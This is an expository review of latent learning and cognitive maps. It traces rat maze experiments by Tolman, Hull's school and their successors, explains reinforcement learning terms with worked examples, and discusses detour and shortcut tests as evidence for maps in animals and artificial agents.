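# Latent learning, detours and shortcuts as evidence for cognitive maps in artificial agents

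## Reward, learning and the idea of a cognitive map

Latent learning is learning that happens without reward and shows in behaviour only when the learner has a reason to use it. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places connect, which a learner can use for goals and routes it did not train on. Both ideas grew out of maze experiments that American psychologists ran on rats from the late 1920s onwards, and psychologists associate both mainly with Edward Tolman of Berkeley. Rats that had spent days wandering a maze with no food in it ran it well almost as soon as food appeared. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze all along.

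Researchers now give similar tests to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment (often a simulated maze) and change with experience. The agent first explores without a goal. The researchers then add a goal or block the usual route with a wall, and record what the agent does on its first attempt. If it succeeds, they take this as evidence that it has stored something like a map. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the same behaviour. Psychologists studying rats debated this question long before it came up for artificial agents.

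### What does a rat learn in a maze?

In the typical experiment, the experimenter puts a hungry rat at the entrance of a maze where some alleys lead onward and others, called blind alleys, are dead ends. The rat wanders through both kinds until it reaches the goal box and eats. That is one trial, and the rat usually gets one a day. The experimenter times each run, counts entries into blind alleys as errors, and averages both measures over a group of rats. Both averages fall from day to day, until the rats go from start to food in a few seconds without a wrong turn.

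Researchers agreed about the learning curves but disagreed about what had changed in the rat. Stimulus-response theory is the view that learning consists of reward strengthening links between situations and actions. Its leading figures included Edward Thorndike, Edwin Guthrie and Kenneth Spence, but Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, credits Clark Hull with perhaps the most complete version. Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. On Hull's account, the drop in hunger strengthens the link between tone and press, and after enough repetitions the tone triggers the press automatically. A rat that runs a maze well has, on this account, learned a string of such habits, one for each junction. To avoid crediting the animal with purposes, Hull advised colleagues to think of it as a self-maintaining robot made of materials as unlike our own as possible.

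Some members of the school gave reward a smaller role. They thought that the correct turn occurs together with the crucial stimuli more often than the wrong turns do, and that this frequency strengthens it. Learning without reward threatens Hull's version in particular.

Tolman agreed with Hull's school that stimuli go into the rat and responses come out, but disagreed about what happens in between. Hull's school compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming calls to outgoing ones. Tolman compared it to a map room. In his view, the rat learns a layout, for example that a right turn at one junction leads to a second junction, where a left turn leads to the food. How the rat uses the layout depends on what it wants at the time.

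Tolman also thought that maps could be narrow or broad. A strip map holds one route from a given start to the food. A comprehensive map covers more of the surroundings, so the animal can still choose sensibly when it starts from somewhere else or finds the usual path closed. The two produce the same behaviour on the original route, so an experimenter has to change something to distinguish them. He thought the conditions that favoured strip maps included brain damage, too few cues, excessive hunger or frustration, and too much repetition of the original path.

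In a plus-shaped maze, different kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour. Goodman describes a version in which the rat always starts from the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. The rat can succeed by learning to turn right or by learning where the food is, and an observer cannot tell which from the training alone. To find out, the experimenter runs a probe trial, a single test under changed conditions, in which the rat starts from the south arm. A rat that learned a turn goes right, into the east arm, while a rat that learned a place goes left, into the west arm. Some rats do each, and Goodman's review finds that the proportions depend on the amount of training and on what the animal can see around the maze. Success on the trained task therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an animal has a cognitive map.

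### Learning and performance

The probe trial relies on the distinction between learning and performance, which Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, trace back to this period. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it varies with circumstances. Learning is the relatively lasting change in knowledge or behaviour that supports later use, including in new situations. They give the example of a person who has just moved to a city and takes the bus to work. The passenger learns the route over many days, but their behaviour doesn't show it until they have to drive.

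A rat that moves slowly through a maze without food may not know the maze, or it may have no reason to hurry, and its error count cannot show which. An experimenter can test for knowledge that the rat's behaviour has not yet shown by giving it a reason to use that knowledge, then observing what it does before it can learn from practice under the new conditions.

Hull, like Tolman, distinguished learning from performance. He separated habit strength, the lasting link between stimulus and response, from the momentary readiness to respond, which also depended on drive, so a fully fed rat could have a strong habit and not act on it. B. F. Skinner had a similar pair of terms. The two camps could therefore agree that animals sometimes learn things that do not show in their behavior, but learning that formed without reward was hard to explain with Hull's theory.

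### What Tolman meant by "map"

Tolman's best-known statement of the idea is a 1948 article, which textbooks commonly present as an early step in bringing mental representations back into psychology. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks this badly distorts the article. On Delmore's reading, Tolman was still a behaviourist, arguing with other behaviourists over whether psychology should give way to physiology. Delmore takes "map" to be a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, for the causes that operate between stimulus and response.

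A fair amount of evidence supports Delmore's reading. Tolman's 1948 article began as a lecture for a general audience, and it closes by applying narrow maps to prejudice and war, which don't involve spatial navigation. A 1949 diagram that Tolman labelled "cognitive map" shows a person whose only path to sex meets with punishment, and whose aggression then turns on an outgroup. Tolman rarely mentioned maps after 1948, and in 1959 he called his whole apparatus of beliefs, expectancies and representations "merely an aid to thinking". One reading that Delmore opposes comes from Amundson's *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable* (1983), which says that Tolman, in modern terms, believed in both picture-like and sentence-like representations.

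Delmore seems right about Tolman's official position, since the 1959 remark is hard to dismiss. The 1948 text fits this reading less well, because Tolman wrote there that something like a map comes to exist in the rat's brain, and he seems to have meant this as more than a figure of speech.

Present-day authors make the stronger claim openly. Nour, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia*, define cognitive maps as structured internal representations, and hold that behaviour can be strong evidence for them and in some cases proof. The term "cognitive map" is therefore used for two claims. The first is that a rat or a program behaves as if it had a map, which summarises its behaviour and predicts more of it. The second is that it has a map inside it, which could be false even if every prediction came true. If Delmore is right, nobody can cite Tolman in support of the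 second claim, which has to rest on later evidence.

Researchers also differ in how broadly they use the term "cognitive map". Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, contrasts Tolman's definition, which identifies a map by the ability to take new shortcuts, with C. R. Gallistel's, which counts any record of space in the nervous system. By Gallistel's definition, a rat that has memorized a single route already has a map, and no detour test could show otherwise. The tests are therefore informative only under the narrower definition.

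### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an animal or artificial agent learns to choose actions that bring reward. In the encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning*, Collins (2024) explains the field's terms using a choice of restaurants. The newcomer from the bus, now on foot and looking for dinner, can serve as a similar example.

The *state* is the newcomer's situation, here the street corner where they are standing. An *action* is something they can do there, such as turning left. *Reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is: say 10 for a good dinner and 0 for everything else. The *value* of a state is the learner's estimate of the total reward to come from there, with later reward counting for less. An *update* is one change to a stored value (or, in a neural network, to the weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections).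 A common rule for updating starts from the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state the learner has just left, r the reward it received, V(s′) the value of the state it has reached, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α sets how large a correction it makes.

In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and every value starts at zero. The newcomer walks from the corner to the restaurant door, goes in and eats well. The step to the door gives no reward and leads to a state with value zero, so the corner's value stays at 0. The step through the door gives a reward of 10, so the door's value rises to 5. On the next visit, the step from corner to door has an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which raises the corner's value to 2.25, so value spreads back from the reward one step per trip.

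*Replay* means making further updates from stored or reconstructed experience, without new contact with the environment. If the newcomer lies in bed after the first dinner and mentally goes over the step from corner to door, the same calculation gives the corner a value of 2.25 without a second trip.

Without the dinner, every reward is zero. If every value also starts at zero, every error is zero, and a month of evening walks doesn't change the values. A learner that stores only values or habits for actions is called a *model-free learner*. Nour and colleagues liken it to the stimulus-response mechanisms of behaviourism.

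The walks could still have taught the newcomer that left at the bakery leads to the square and straight on leads to the river. A *transition model* is a stored estimate of which state follows each action in each state, and a *model-based learner* uses one to work out what to do. It can learn its model without any reward. When a colleague mentions a good restaurant on the square, the newcomer can find a route there that evening, and if roadworks close a street, they can delete one entry from their model and work out another route. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace a line of research from the old debate over cognitive maps to the contrast between learners with and without such a model, though they treat the two as ends of a spectrum.

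### The tests, and what they are supposed to show

Immediate competence means reaching a goal as soon as it appears, before any rewarded trial has given feedback. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks a known route and the learner must choose another. In a shortcut test, a shorter route that the learner has never travelled becomes available. The first attempts matter most in both tests, because a model-free learner will often find a working route eventually by trial and error.

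Detours and shortcuts require slightly different knowledge. A learner can build a detour from steps it has already taken, but a true shortcut includes a step it has never taken, which a record of past transitions does not contain. The learner has to work out that step from other information, perhaps a sense of distance and direction, or what it can see through a new opening.

In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) applies the reasoning to small software agents built from coupled oscillators. The agents explored a grid without external reward, and then a goal appeared. Trappe measured their success before any rewarded trial and on probes that required new paths. When a learner does something that its rewarded training did not teach, we can infer, as the best available explanation, that it stored structure from its earlier experience and that this structure transfers to the new problem. The inference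 is only as strong as the case against the alternatives.

Behaviour that seems untrained was sometimes learned in training. Bennett points out that a wild animal's apparently new shortcut may be an old one, and that an observer can be sure only by tracking the animal beforehand. Reward can also be present in a phase that the experimenter calls unrewarded. For example, a rat may find it mildly rewarding to return to its home cage after reaching the goal box. Trappe's agents received curiosity signals and a penalty for each step while they explored. Such signals can change stored values before any goal exists, so, unlike in the example of the newcomer's month of walks, the values may not all be zero.

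A simpler cue may also explain the result. An animal can head for a familiar landmark that it now sees from a new angle. It can also use path integration, a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled, to return straight to the start without remembering any landmarks. Delmore stresses that in Tolman's most famous shortcut experiment, a visible light marked the goal in both training and test. An artificial agent that senses the direction of its goal can likewise take a new shortcut without a cognitive map, by moving in that direction.

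The comparison group may also have had less training. Suppose an agent that explores and then replays its experience does better than one that only explores. It may have stored more structure, but it has also had more time and made more updates, and extra updates alone took the newcomer's corner from 0 to 2.25 overnight. The remedy is a matched control, a comparison condition with the same time, data or number of updates as the condition under test. The choice of what to match matters, because an agent that sits idle while the other replays has had the same time but made none of the extra updates.

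## Rat experiments in which the reward came late

Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at Berkeley, named latent learning in *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats* (1929). His maze had six units in a row, and in each the rat had to choose between an alley that led onward and a blind alley. Doors stopped the rats from going back. The rats were hungry, and each made one run a day.

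Blodgett's control rats found food in the goal box at the end of every run. A second group found none there for the first six days, and Blodgett fed them in their home cages about two hours after each run. From day seven on, they always found food in the goal box. A third group first found food there on day three.

As long as there was no food, the rats' errors hardly fell. In *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* ("Learning without reinforcement"), a review of the experiments that followed, Croake (1973) notes that the rats entered as many blind alleys on day seven as on day one. After the first meal, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the control rats. Blodgett concluded that the unrewarded rats had learned much more on the earlier runs than they had shown.

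Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), with more rats and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. All the rats were hungry and ran the maze once a day for 17 days. One group always found food in the goal box and one never did. A late-fed group found food there only from day 11 on.

The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure drawn from the 1930 data, shows that the never-fed rats also improved slightly over the 17 days. The late-fed rats improved just as slightly for ten days, and then their errors dropped sharply on day 12. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, another textbook figure, shows them matching the always-fed rats from day 12 onwards. Ormrod (2008) points out that the late-fed rats did slightly better than the always-fed ones.

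### What one meal could teach

The drop came on day 12 because on day 11 the rats could not know there was food in the maze until they reached the goal box. By the time they had a reason to hurry, they had completed one rewarded run. Strictly speaking, then, unlike Trappe's test of artificial agents, the experiment did not measure immediate competence.

However, one meal should not have taught the rats much. Under the update rule from the restaurant example, if all values start at zero, the first reward changes only the value of the last step. On its next run, a learner using this rule would choose better at only the last of the fourteen junctions. The always-fed rats had also eaten once in the maze before their second run, yet they took many days to reach a low error rate. The late-fed rats reached it after one meal, so the ten runs without food must have made the difference.

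It is less clear what the rats had gained from those runs. They might have learned the layout, formed weak habits, or simply stopped being afraid of the apparatus. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, thought the late-food design could not settle this because it has no adequate control group. Rats that get food from the start differ from late-fed rats in more than one way by the time of the comparison. If the control rats sit in a box instead, they miss the experience of running a maze, and if they run a different maze, what they learn there may interfere with the test.

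Other experimenters got around this by letting rats explore an empty maze freely before any food appeared. A control group can then spend the same time somewhere else. Haney (1931) gave rats 72 hours in a maze over four nights, while control rats spent those nights in a rectangular alley with no dead ends. He fed both groups in their cages during the day. When food appeared in the maze, Croake reports, the explorers began with half as many errors as the control rats, and they kept their lead through 18 days of testing. The alley was a reasonable control for time and handling, but not for experience with dead ends, which turned out to matter.

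### Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty

Tolman thought the best demonstration of latent learning was probably an experiment done at Iowa by Kenneth Spence, a leading stimulus-response theorist, and Ronald Lippitt. The experiment, first reported in 1940, used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Before each day's runs, the rats could eat and drink as much as they wanted. They made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. After each run the experimenters moved the rat to a cage with other rats, which seems to have motivated it to keep running.

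Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty, choosing the need that went against each rat's habit, so a rat that had tended to go to the food side was now thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right and the thirsty rats did the opposite, a statistically significant difference.

Blodgett changed what was in the maze, so his rats had to discover the change before they could respond to it. Spence and Lippitt changed only what the rats wanted. Their rats had been exposed to everything they needed to know during training, so their first choice was a fair test, and a correct one showed immediate competence. But they needed to know much less than they would in a 14-unit maze, which has 14 places to go wrong. A rat could pass by remembering that food was on the left and water on the right. The experiment therefore showed that rats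 notice things they don't currently want, but not that they know how a large number of places connect.

Others had mixed results with the design. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale (1948) got a positive result with a T-maze in which each arm had an extra turn at the end. Their rats made 40 training runs while neither hungry nor thirsty, and chose correctly when the experimenters made them hungry or thirsty. Kendler (1947) ran rats in an ordinary T-maze and found no significant preference. Croake blames the dry biscuit Kendler used and the sample of only 12 rats. Maltzman's rats also failed. They had to push past the food or water to reach a cage with a companion in it, and Croake suggests that they were too interested in the companion to notice the food or water.

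These excuses are plausible, but reviewers thought of them after seeing the results. The day after the original experiment, Spence and Lippitt swapped the rats' needs, but the rats did not switch sides. Perhaps a single rewarded run had already created a preference strong enough to override what the rats knew about the other arm.

The results were even harder to interpret in a related design, where the rats have a strong need during training but the maze also contains something they don't need. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats with water on one side and food on the other, then made them hungry. The rats kept going to the water. They may still have learned where the food was, as an experiment by Walker (1951) suggests. After ten days of similar training, 95% of Walker's thirsty rats were choosing the water side. Walker then took the water away and kept running the thirsty rats for seven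 more days, until they chose each side half the time. When he made them hungry, they went to the food side significantly more often than chance.

Walker's result suggests that the rats in the earlier experiment may have known where the food was, but that a strong habit of running to the water kept them from showing it. Experience with hunger and thirst also seems to help. Tolman and others suggested that a rat has to learn to tell the two apart. After Christie (1952) gave rats practice with both and some free exploration of an elevated runway, they chose the correct side whichever way their need changed.

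### Removal from the maze as a hidden reward

Followers of Hull had several ways of explaining these results without assuming that rats form a map. The simplest was that the unfed rats still got a reward, because the experimenter took them out of the maze from the same place after every run. This would explain why Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats improved a little.

Buxton (1940) designed an experiment to exclude this. His rats spent three nights in a maze of 12 T-shaped units, and he put them in and took them out at various points so that they could not associate release with the goal box. He then made them hungry, placed them directly in the goal box, let them eat a few bites of food there for the first time and moved them to the start. The rats that had explored the maze found their way back well. Buxton thus tested their knowledge of a large maze before they had ever made a run that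 ended in food, which neither Blodgett nor Spence and Lippitt did.

John Seward (1949) used a simpler maze, a T with a different box at the end of each arm. His rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days and for a few minutes on the fourth. He then kept each rat in a waiting box for about 25 minutes, fed it in one of the end boxes, and immediately moved it to the start. Most rats chose the arm that led to the box where they had just eaten. Control rats that were treated the same way but never explored the maze did no better than chance.

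Removal from the maze can't explain Seward's result. Even if the explorers found leaving rewarding, they couldn't have learned from it which arm to choose after a meal in one particular box. Removal can't explain Spence and Lippitt's result either, because their rats were taken to the companions' cage after runs to either side. Croake considers Seward's experiment and a similar one of his own from 1971 the strongest evidence against Hull, because he thinks they excluded every possible reward during exploration. That claim is slightly too strong, since exploring may itself be rewarding, but a reward for exploring in general would still not favour the correct arm.

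### Learning to avoid blind alleys

Another reply was that the rats had learned something during the unfed runs, but only a habit of avoiding blind alleys. A rat that enters a blind alley has to stop and turn around, which it may find unpleasant. According to Philip Jensen, rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

Meehl and MacCorquodale worked out how this could produce the sudden drop in errors. In Hull's later theory, the tendency to make a response (its reaction potential) depends on a product:

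reaction potential = habit strength × drive × incentive

Drive is the strength of the need, such as hunger. Incentive, which Hull wrote as K, reflects the reward the animal has come to expect, and Croake says that the latent learning experiments led Hull to add it. Suppose that ten days of wandering leave a rat with a habit strength of 0.4 for the correct turn and 0.3 for the blind alley. If drive and incentive are both 1, the two reaction potentials are 0.4 and 0.3. Hull thought that reaction potentials also fluctuate at random, so with such a small gap the rat will often choose the blind alley. If one meal then raises the incentive to 5, the reaction potentials become 2.0 and 1.5. The gap is now five times as large, so the rat makes far fewer errors even though it has learned nothing new about any junction.

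For Meehl and MacCorquodale, the multiplier is a learned food drive, which the first meal attaches to the sights and smells of the maze, but the calculation is the same. This explanation is good because it fits both the sudden drop and the modest improvement before the food arrived, which shows that there was already a small difference to multiply. It fits Blodgett's flat curves less well, although a small difference in habit strength might not show in an error count.

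MacCorquodale and Meehl (1951) then tested part of the idea by building a copy of Blodgett's maze and letting hungry rats explore it for two days with no food or water in it. When the rats were later put at the entrance and allowed to move freely, they already tended to avoid the blind alleys and take the correct path. The psychologists concluded that escape from a dead end had acted as the reward.

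Philip Jensen went further and varied the dead ends. He built mazes out of hexagons, with movable blocks that could turn any passage into a blind alley, and ran three studies:

- In a maze with blind alleys, rats that had explored for six hours did better once food appeared than rats that had spent the same time in a small practice maze.
- When blocks confined the rats to the correct path while they explored, so that they never met a dead end, exploring gave them no advantage in the tests.
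- When there were no blocks, so that the rats explored a network in which every alley led somewhere, there was no advantage either, and some sign that exploring made the early tests harder.

He took this as support for elicitation theory, which he had learned from his supervisor, M. R. Denny. According to the theory, animals tire of stimuli they meet repeatedly and begin to avoid them, so the rats would tire of dead ends.

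These results cast serious doubt on treating faster learning after exploration as proof of a map, but less doubt on the existence of maps. The rats confined to the correct path could not learn where the dead ends were, and Philip Jensen himself called the design of that study unclear. The open network had many good routes to the food, so knowing the layout would have helped the rats less. The groups were also small, and studies with small groups often miss real differences.

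The multiplier also cannot explain the results from the two-arm mazes, because it can only enlarge a preference the rat already has. Spence and Lippitt deliberately tested rats against their preferences, so a multiplier would have sent the rats the wrong way. Herb (1940) ran rats without reward and then put food in the blind alleys, and Croake lists the result as positive. Rats that had only learned to avoid dead ends should have been worse than usual at finding that food.

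This reply applies more strongly to Buxton's experiment, because his rats could have avoided the dead ends without knowing where they were going. The experiments that best exclude the blind-alley explanation mostly used mazes with only two arms, which have very little layout to learn.

### Hull's anticipatory goal responses

Hull also had a more general answer, which he had begun to develop around 1930. When a rat eats, it salivates, chews and licks. These responses become linked to whatever the rat can see and smell in the goal box. Some of them don't require food, so they can also occur earlier on the route, when the rat meets something similar. Hull called these early responses fractional anticipatory goal reactions. A faint chewing movement, for example, produces sensations that can act as a stimulus for further behaviour. A rat at a junction might salivate a little more when it faces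 one arm than the other, and go that way.

This gives the stimulus-response theorist something that works like an expectation of food without being a map. It also suggests how one meal could change the rat's behavior throughout a maze. If the alleys look and smell like the goal box, then after the first meal they will all set off these small responses, which give the rat a reason to move along.

A follower of Hull can explain Spence and Lippitt's result in the same way. Even a rat that isn't hungry may make slight eating movements when it passes food, and drinking movements when it passes water. If it learns to anticipate these movements at the junction, later hunger or thirst could make it more likely to choose the matching arm.

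Tolman and Henry Gleitman (1949) had 25 rats find food nine times in each of two different end boxes, so neither arm was rewarded more often. They then took the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and gave each rat a single test run. Of the 25 rats, 22 avoided the arm that led to the shock box.

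The rats had never received a shock in the maze, so they could not have formed a habit of turning away at the junction. They must have connected the arm with the box at its end, and the box with the shock. Hull's theory can explain this if, during training, the rats had come to make different anticipatory responses at the junction for each box. The shock would then have made one set of responses frightening.

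Seward's control rats are some evidence against this account. They too had eaten in a distinctive box just before the test, yet they chose at random. So the spread of eating responses from the box to similar-looking parts of the maze isn't enough to produce correct choices. To choose correctly, rats had to have learned which arm led to which box while they explored, before there was any food. Philip Jensen notes that Seward, who leaned towards stimulus-response theory himself, eventually proposed a "surrogate response" inside the brain. Such a response occurs at a junction and stands for what lies beyond it, so it is hard to distinguish from a small piece of a map.

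Seward's follow-up experiment is a reason for caution in the other direction. He kept swapping the end boxes while some rats explored, so that they could rely only on place. For others, he hung cloth over the alleys to hide the cues outside the maze, and fed them in a box he had moved behind the start. Both groups chose at random. Rats with a robust map might have coped with losing one kind of cue. Leeper (1935) moved his boxes around the room before feeding the rats in them, and his rats also failed to choose correctly. Whatever these rats had learned was closely tied to the sights and surfaces present when they learned it.

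### Forty-four results

The controversy produced a large literature. Thistlethwaite's 1951 review in *Psychological Bulletin* listed 76 references, and Philip Jensen counted at least thirty more studies in the following six years. Thistlethwaite sorted the experiments into four designs, and Croake used the same scheme when he listed positive and negative results in 1973:

| Design | Positive | Negative |
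|---|---|---|
| Runs through the maze without food, then food | 6 | 2 |
| Free exploration or similar training, then a meal or a shock | 9 | 2 |
| Rats with no need for food or water pass both, then become hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Rats with one need pass a reward for another, then the need changes | 6 | 11 |

In total, there are 27 positive results and 17 negative ones. Eleven of the negative results come from the design in which a strong need competes with what the rat might notice. The other three designs together have 21 positive results and six negative ones.

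I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, and a reader should not either.

Croake counts Karn and Porter (1946) as positive although he says that their differences were not statistically significant. He puts MacCorquodale and Meehl's study with a copy of Blodgett's maze among the studies of rats without needs, although those rats were hungry and the maze was empty. He finds a fault in almost every negative study and rarely in a positive one. Some of the faults are real. The two studies that failed to repeat Blodgett's result used dry food instead of his wet mash, and the rats in one of them, by Reynolds (1945), had already run other mazes. But a reviewer who looked as hard for faults in the positive studies would probably have found some too.

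Even so, the experiments on the list suggest that rats can learn something without an obvious reward. Croake goes further, concluding that the evidence gives considerable support to cognitive theories like Tolman's. But learning without reward doesn't by itself show that rats form a map, and these experiments don't provide the additional evidence needed.

In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He found three recurring claims that he considers wrong: that the latent learning experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that a cognitive map was therefore the only explanation left. The blind-alley experiments alone show that behavioural theories could offer explanations, though not equally good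 ones for every result.

Robert Jensen also objects to textbooks' description of B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement was necessary for learning. Croake describes Skinner the same way, so the mistake, if it is one, also appears outside introductory books.

### Latent learning after brain damage

Lesion studies are another way to test for a map. If latent learning depends on a map held in a particular part of the brain, then damage there should remove the benefit of exploring but leave ordinary rewarded learning mostly intact. The obvious candidate is the hippocampus, which lies deep in the brain and matters for memory and navigation.

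Kimble and Greene (1968, *Absence of latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*) let rats explore a maze with several alleys for four five-minute periods, when the rats were not hungry or thirsty, and trained them in it afterwards. Exploring first reduced errors in normal rats but not in rats with hippocampal damage.

Means soon found the opposite in a T-maze (*Latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*). Before training, six of 12 rats with hippocampal damage and five of 11 with damage to the cortex ran through the maze 16 times, again without being hungry or thirsty. In both groups, these rats later learned the correct side in fewer trials than the others.

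The two results are compatible if the hippocampus matters for learning a more complicated layout and not for getting used to a T-maze. A rat that has already been in a maze may learn faster there just because it is calmer, which requires no knowledge of the layout. But Means's rats also had more separate exposures, and there were only a few of them in each condition.

Later work also suggests that latent learning involves more than one ability and depends on more than one part of the brain. Wirsig and Grill (1982) found that rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, did as well as normal rats on a latent learning task that used the taste of salt. Myers and colleagues (2000) found that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, had particular difficulty with a latent learning task that required them to form new representations.

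### Mice in a labyrinth

The error curves of 1929 and 1930 are averages over groups of rats, with one run per rat per day, so they can't show what an individual animal learned from one minute to the next. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recorded individual mice continuously as they moved between a home cage and a dark, branching maze with 63 junctions and 64 end points. Thirsty mice could get water at one of the end points, while other mice had water at home and explored a maze without any.

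A mouse made about 2,000 turning decisions an hour. The thirsty mice learned to run correctly to the water after about ten rewards, which the researchers estimate is a thousand times faster than mice learn in standard laboratory tasks with two options. Many improved abruptly. This looks like the sudden drop in Tolman and Honzik's error curve, here in single animals. It isn't strictly latent learning, though, because the water was there from the beginning.

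The trip home comes closer to Tolman's question because no one trained the mice to make it. Mice often took the direct way out on their first return from deep inside the maze, which they could have done with a map or by path integration. They also explored efficiently, but the researchers could explain most of this with simple rules about which way to turn next that require no memory of places already visited.

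## Detours and shortcuts in animals

The late-reward experiments left open whether rats learn how places connect. Tolman and his collaborators tested this in two experiments. In the detour experiment they blocked a path that the rats knew, and in the shortcut experiment they also opened paths that the rats had never travelled. Other psychologists have replicated the detour result but disagree about what it means. The shortcut result has mostly failed to replicate.

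### The "insight" maze

Tolman and Honzik published the detour experiment in 1930 as *"Insight" in Rats*. By insight, Tolman meant a sudden reorganisation of what an animal already knows. The maze was a set of raised runways with three paths from one junction to the food. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 was longer and rejoined path 1 for the last stretch before the food. Path 3 was the longest and did not include that shared stretch.

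Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, reconstructed the procedure for a computer simulation:

1. On day 1, each rat made one forced run along each path and then nine free runs. By the end of the day, it was expected to prefer path 1.
2. On days 2 to 14, a block closed path 1 before the point where path 2 rejoined it. The rat ran up path 1, met the block and went back to the junction, where it had to choose between path 2 and path 3. Rats preferred path 2. Two of the twelve runs each day had no block, to keep up the preference for path 1.
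3. On day 15, the block stood on the shared stretch instead. The rat again ran up path 1, met the block and went back to the junction. Path 2 was now useless, because it led to the same block.

A rat that has only habits should take path 2 on day 15, because that turn has always led to food when path 1 was closed, and the rat has taken it far more often than the turn into path 3.

The update rule from the restaurant example gives the same prediction. Suppose the three paths take 5, 7 and 10 steps, the food is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. A well-trained model-free learner then values the turns into paths 1, 2 and 3 at 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6, 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 and 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9. When it reaches the block on path 1, it lowers the values of the steps it has just taken, which do not include the turn into path 2. That turn keeps its value of 5.3, so the learner takes path 2 and runs into the block again. A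 model-based learner can delete the blocked step from its transition model. Paths 1 and 2 both use that step, so only path 3 still leads to the food.

Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to take path 3. As in any detour test, the first run after the change is the cleanest evidence.

### Other explanations of the detour

Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien* ("Tolman and Pavlovian conditioning"), write that Ciancia went back to the original report of this result in 1991 and found that later diagrams of the maze, including some of Tolman's own, were incomplete or wrong. Accounts of the number of trials were also careless, and the experiment's method had several serious flaws. However, Dove and Thompson had repeated the experiment in 1943 without the worst of these flaws, and their rats behaved like Tolman and Honzik's.

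Dove and Thompson suggested a simpler explanation for the result. During training, rats had bumped into a gate at the far end of path 2, which may have made that end unpleasant. Both ends of path 2 met path 1 at a right angle, so a rat coming back from the block might have mistaken the entrance for the exit and avoided it. Caldwell and Jones (1954) tested this in a maze where the two ends of path 2 looked very different, and their rats still chose path 3.

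Bouchekioua and colleagues prefer an explanation based on sensory preconditioning, a form of conditioning that Brogden described in 1939. An animal first learns that two neutral stimuli, such as a light and a tone, go together, and then that the tone predicts a shock. It then fears the light, although it has never received a shock after the light. On this account, the rats in the maze learned that paths 1 and 2 both lead to the shared stretch, and on day 15 they learned that this stretch ends in a block. They then avoided path 2 because it predicts the shared stretch, which predicts the block.

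This explanation fits the rat's choice well without assuming that the rat has a mental picture of the maze. But the associations it relies on record which places follow which, and the rat uses them to reject a route it has never found blocked. By the definition used here, that is a small part of a cognitive map, though the disagreement is partly about whether to call it one.

Rats do not always make this kind of inference. In an experiment Tolman described in 1932, rats learned to go through a white curtain, which led to food, and not through a black one, which led to a dead end and a shock. Tolman then put them directly into the food compartment and shocked them there. Back at the start, they ran through the white curtain to the food compartment as readily as before. They stopped only after being shocked at the end of their own runs. A rat using a map should have hesitated on the first run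 after the shock in the food compartment, and most of Tolman and Gleitman's rats did avoid the shock box on their first run. Tolman accepted that conditioning explained the 1932 result. In the insight maze, the rats reached the block on foot, which may have made it easier for them to connect the block with the rest of the route.

### How much a rat needs to know for a detour

Martinet and colleagues' simulation suggests that a simple map could be enough to pass the detour test. Their 40 simulated rats stored which places were next to each other and which movement led from one to the next. To plan a route, the program sent a signal from the food back through these links, weakening it at each one. The simulated rat then followed the strongest signal, which marked the shortest open route. A block on the stretch shared by paths 1 and 2 stopped the signal along both, so the simulated rats took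 path 3 significantly more often than path 2.

In a maze four times as large, the signal faded before it reached the junction. The simulated rats then chose between paths 2 and 3 at random, unless the program also had a coarser layer that represented whole alleys. A learner with a correct map can therefore still fail a detour test because its planning doesn't reach far enough.

The simulation represents the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning. In *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, Spiers and Gilbert (2015) reviewed brain recordings, scans and lesion studies and found that the prefrontal cortex responds consistently to detours and the hippocampus does not, which gives this choice some support.

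Researchers also use the word "detour" for tests in which an animal sees food behind a barrier and has to go around the barrier to reach it. According to the review *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, such tests are suited to studying working memory and route planning when the food goes out of sight on the way. In one such test, octopuses saw a reward, entered an opaque corridor and had to choose between two openings at its end. They chose correctly about three times in four. They had to remember a position they had just seen, but did not need to know how a network of places connects.

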